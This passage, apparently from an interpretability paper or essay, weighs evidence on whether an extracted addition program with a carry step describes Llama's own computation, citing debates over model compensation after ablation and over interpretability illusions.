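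Neither sign is conclusive. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for a missing part, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the part was unused. Researchers also disagree about what makes a match false. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described illusions that rely on directions the network ignores, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not wrong in itself. Still, even if an extracted addition program with a carry step matched all of Llama's answers and passed the swap test, the evidence from erasing the two dimensions would count against treating that step as the model's own.
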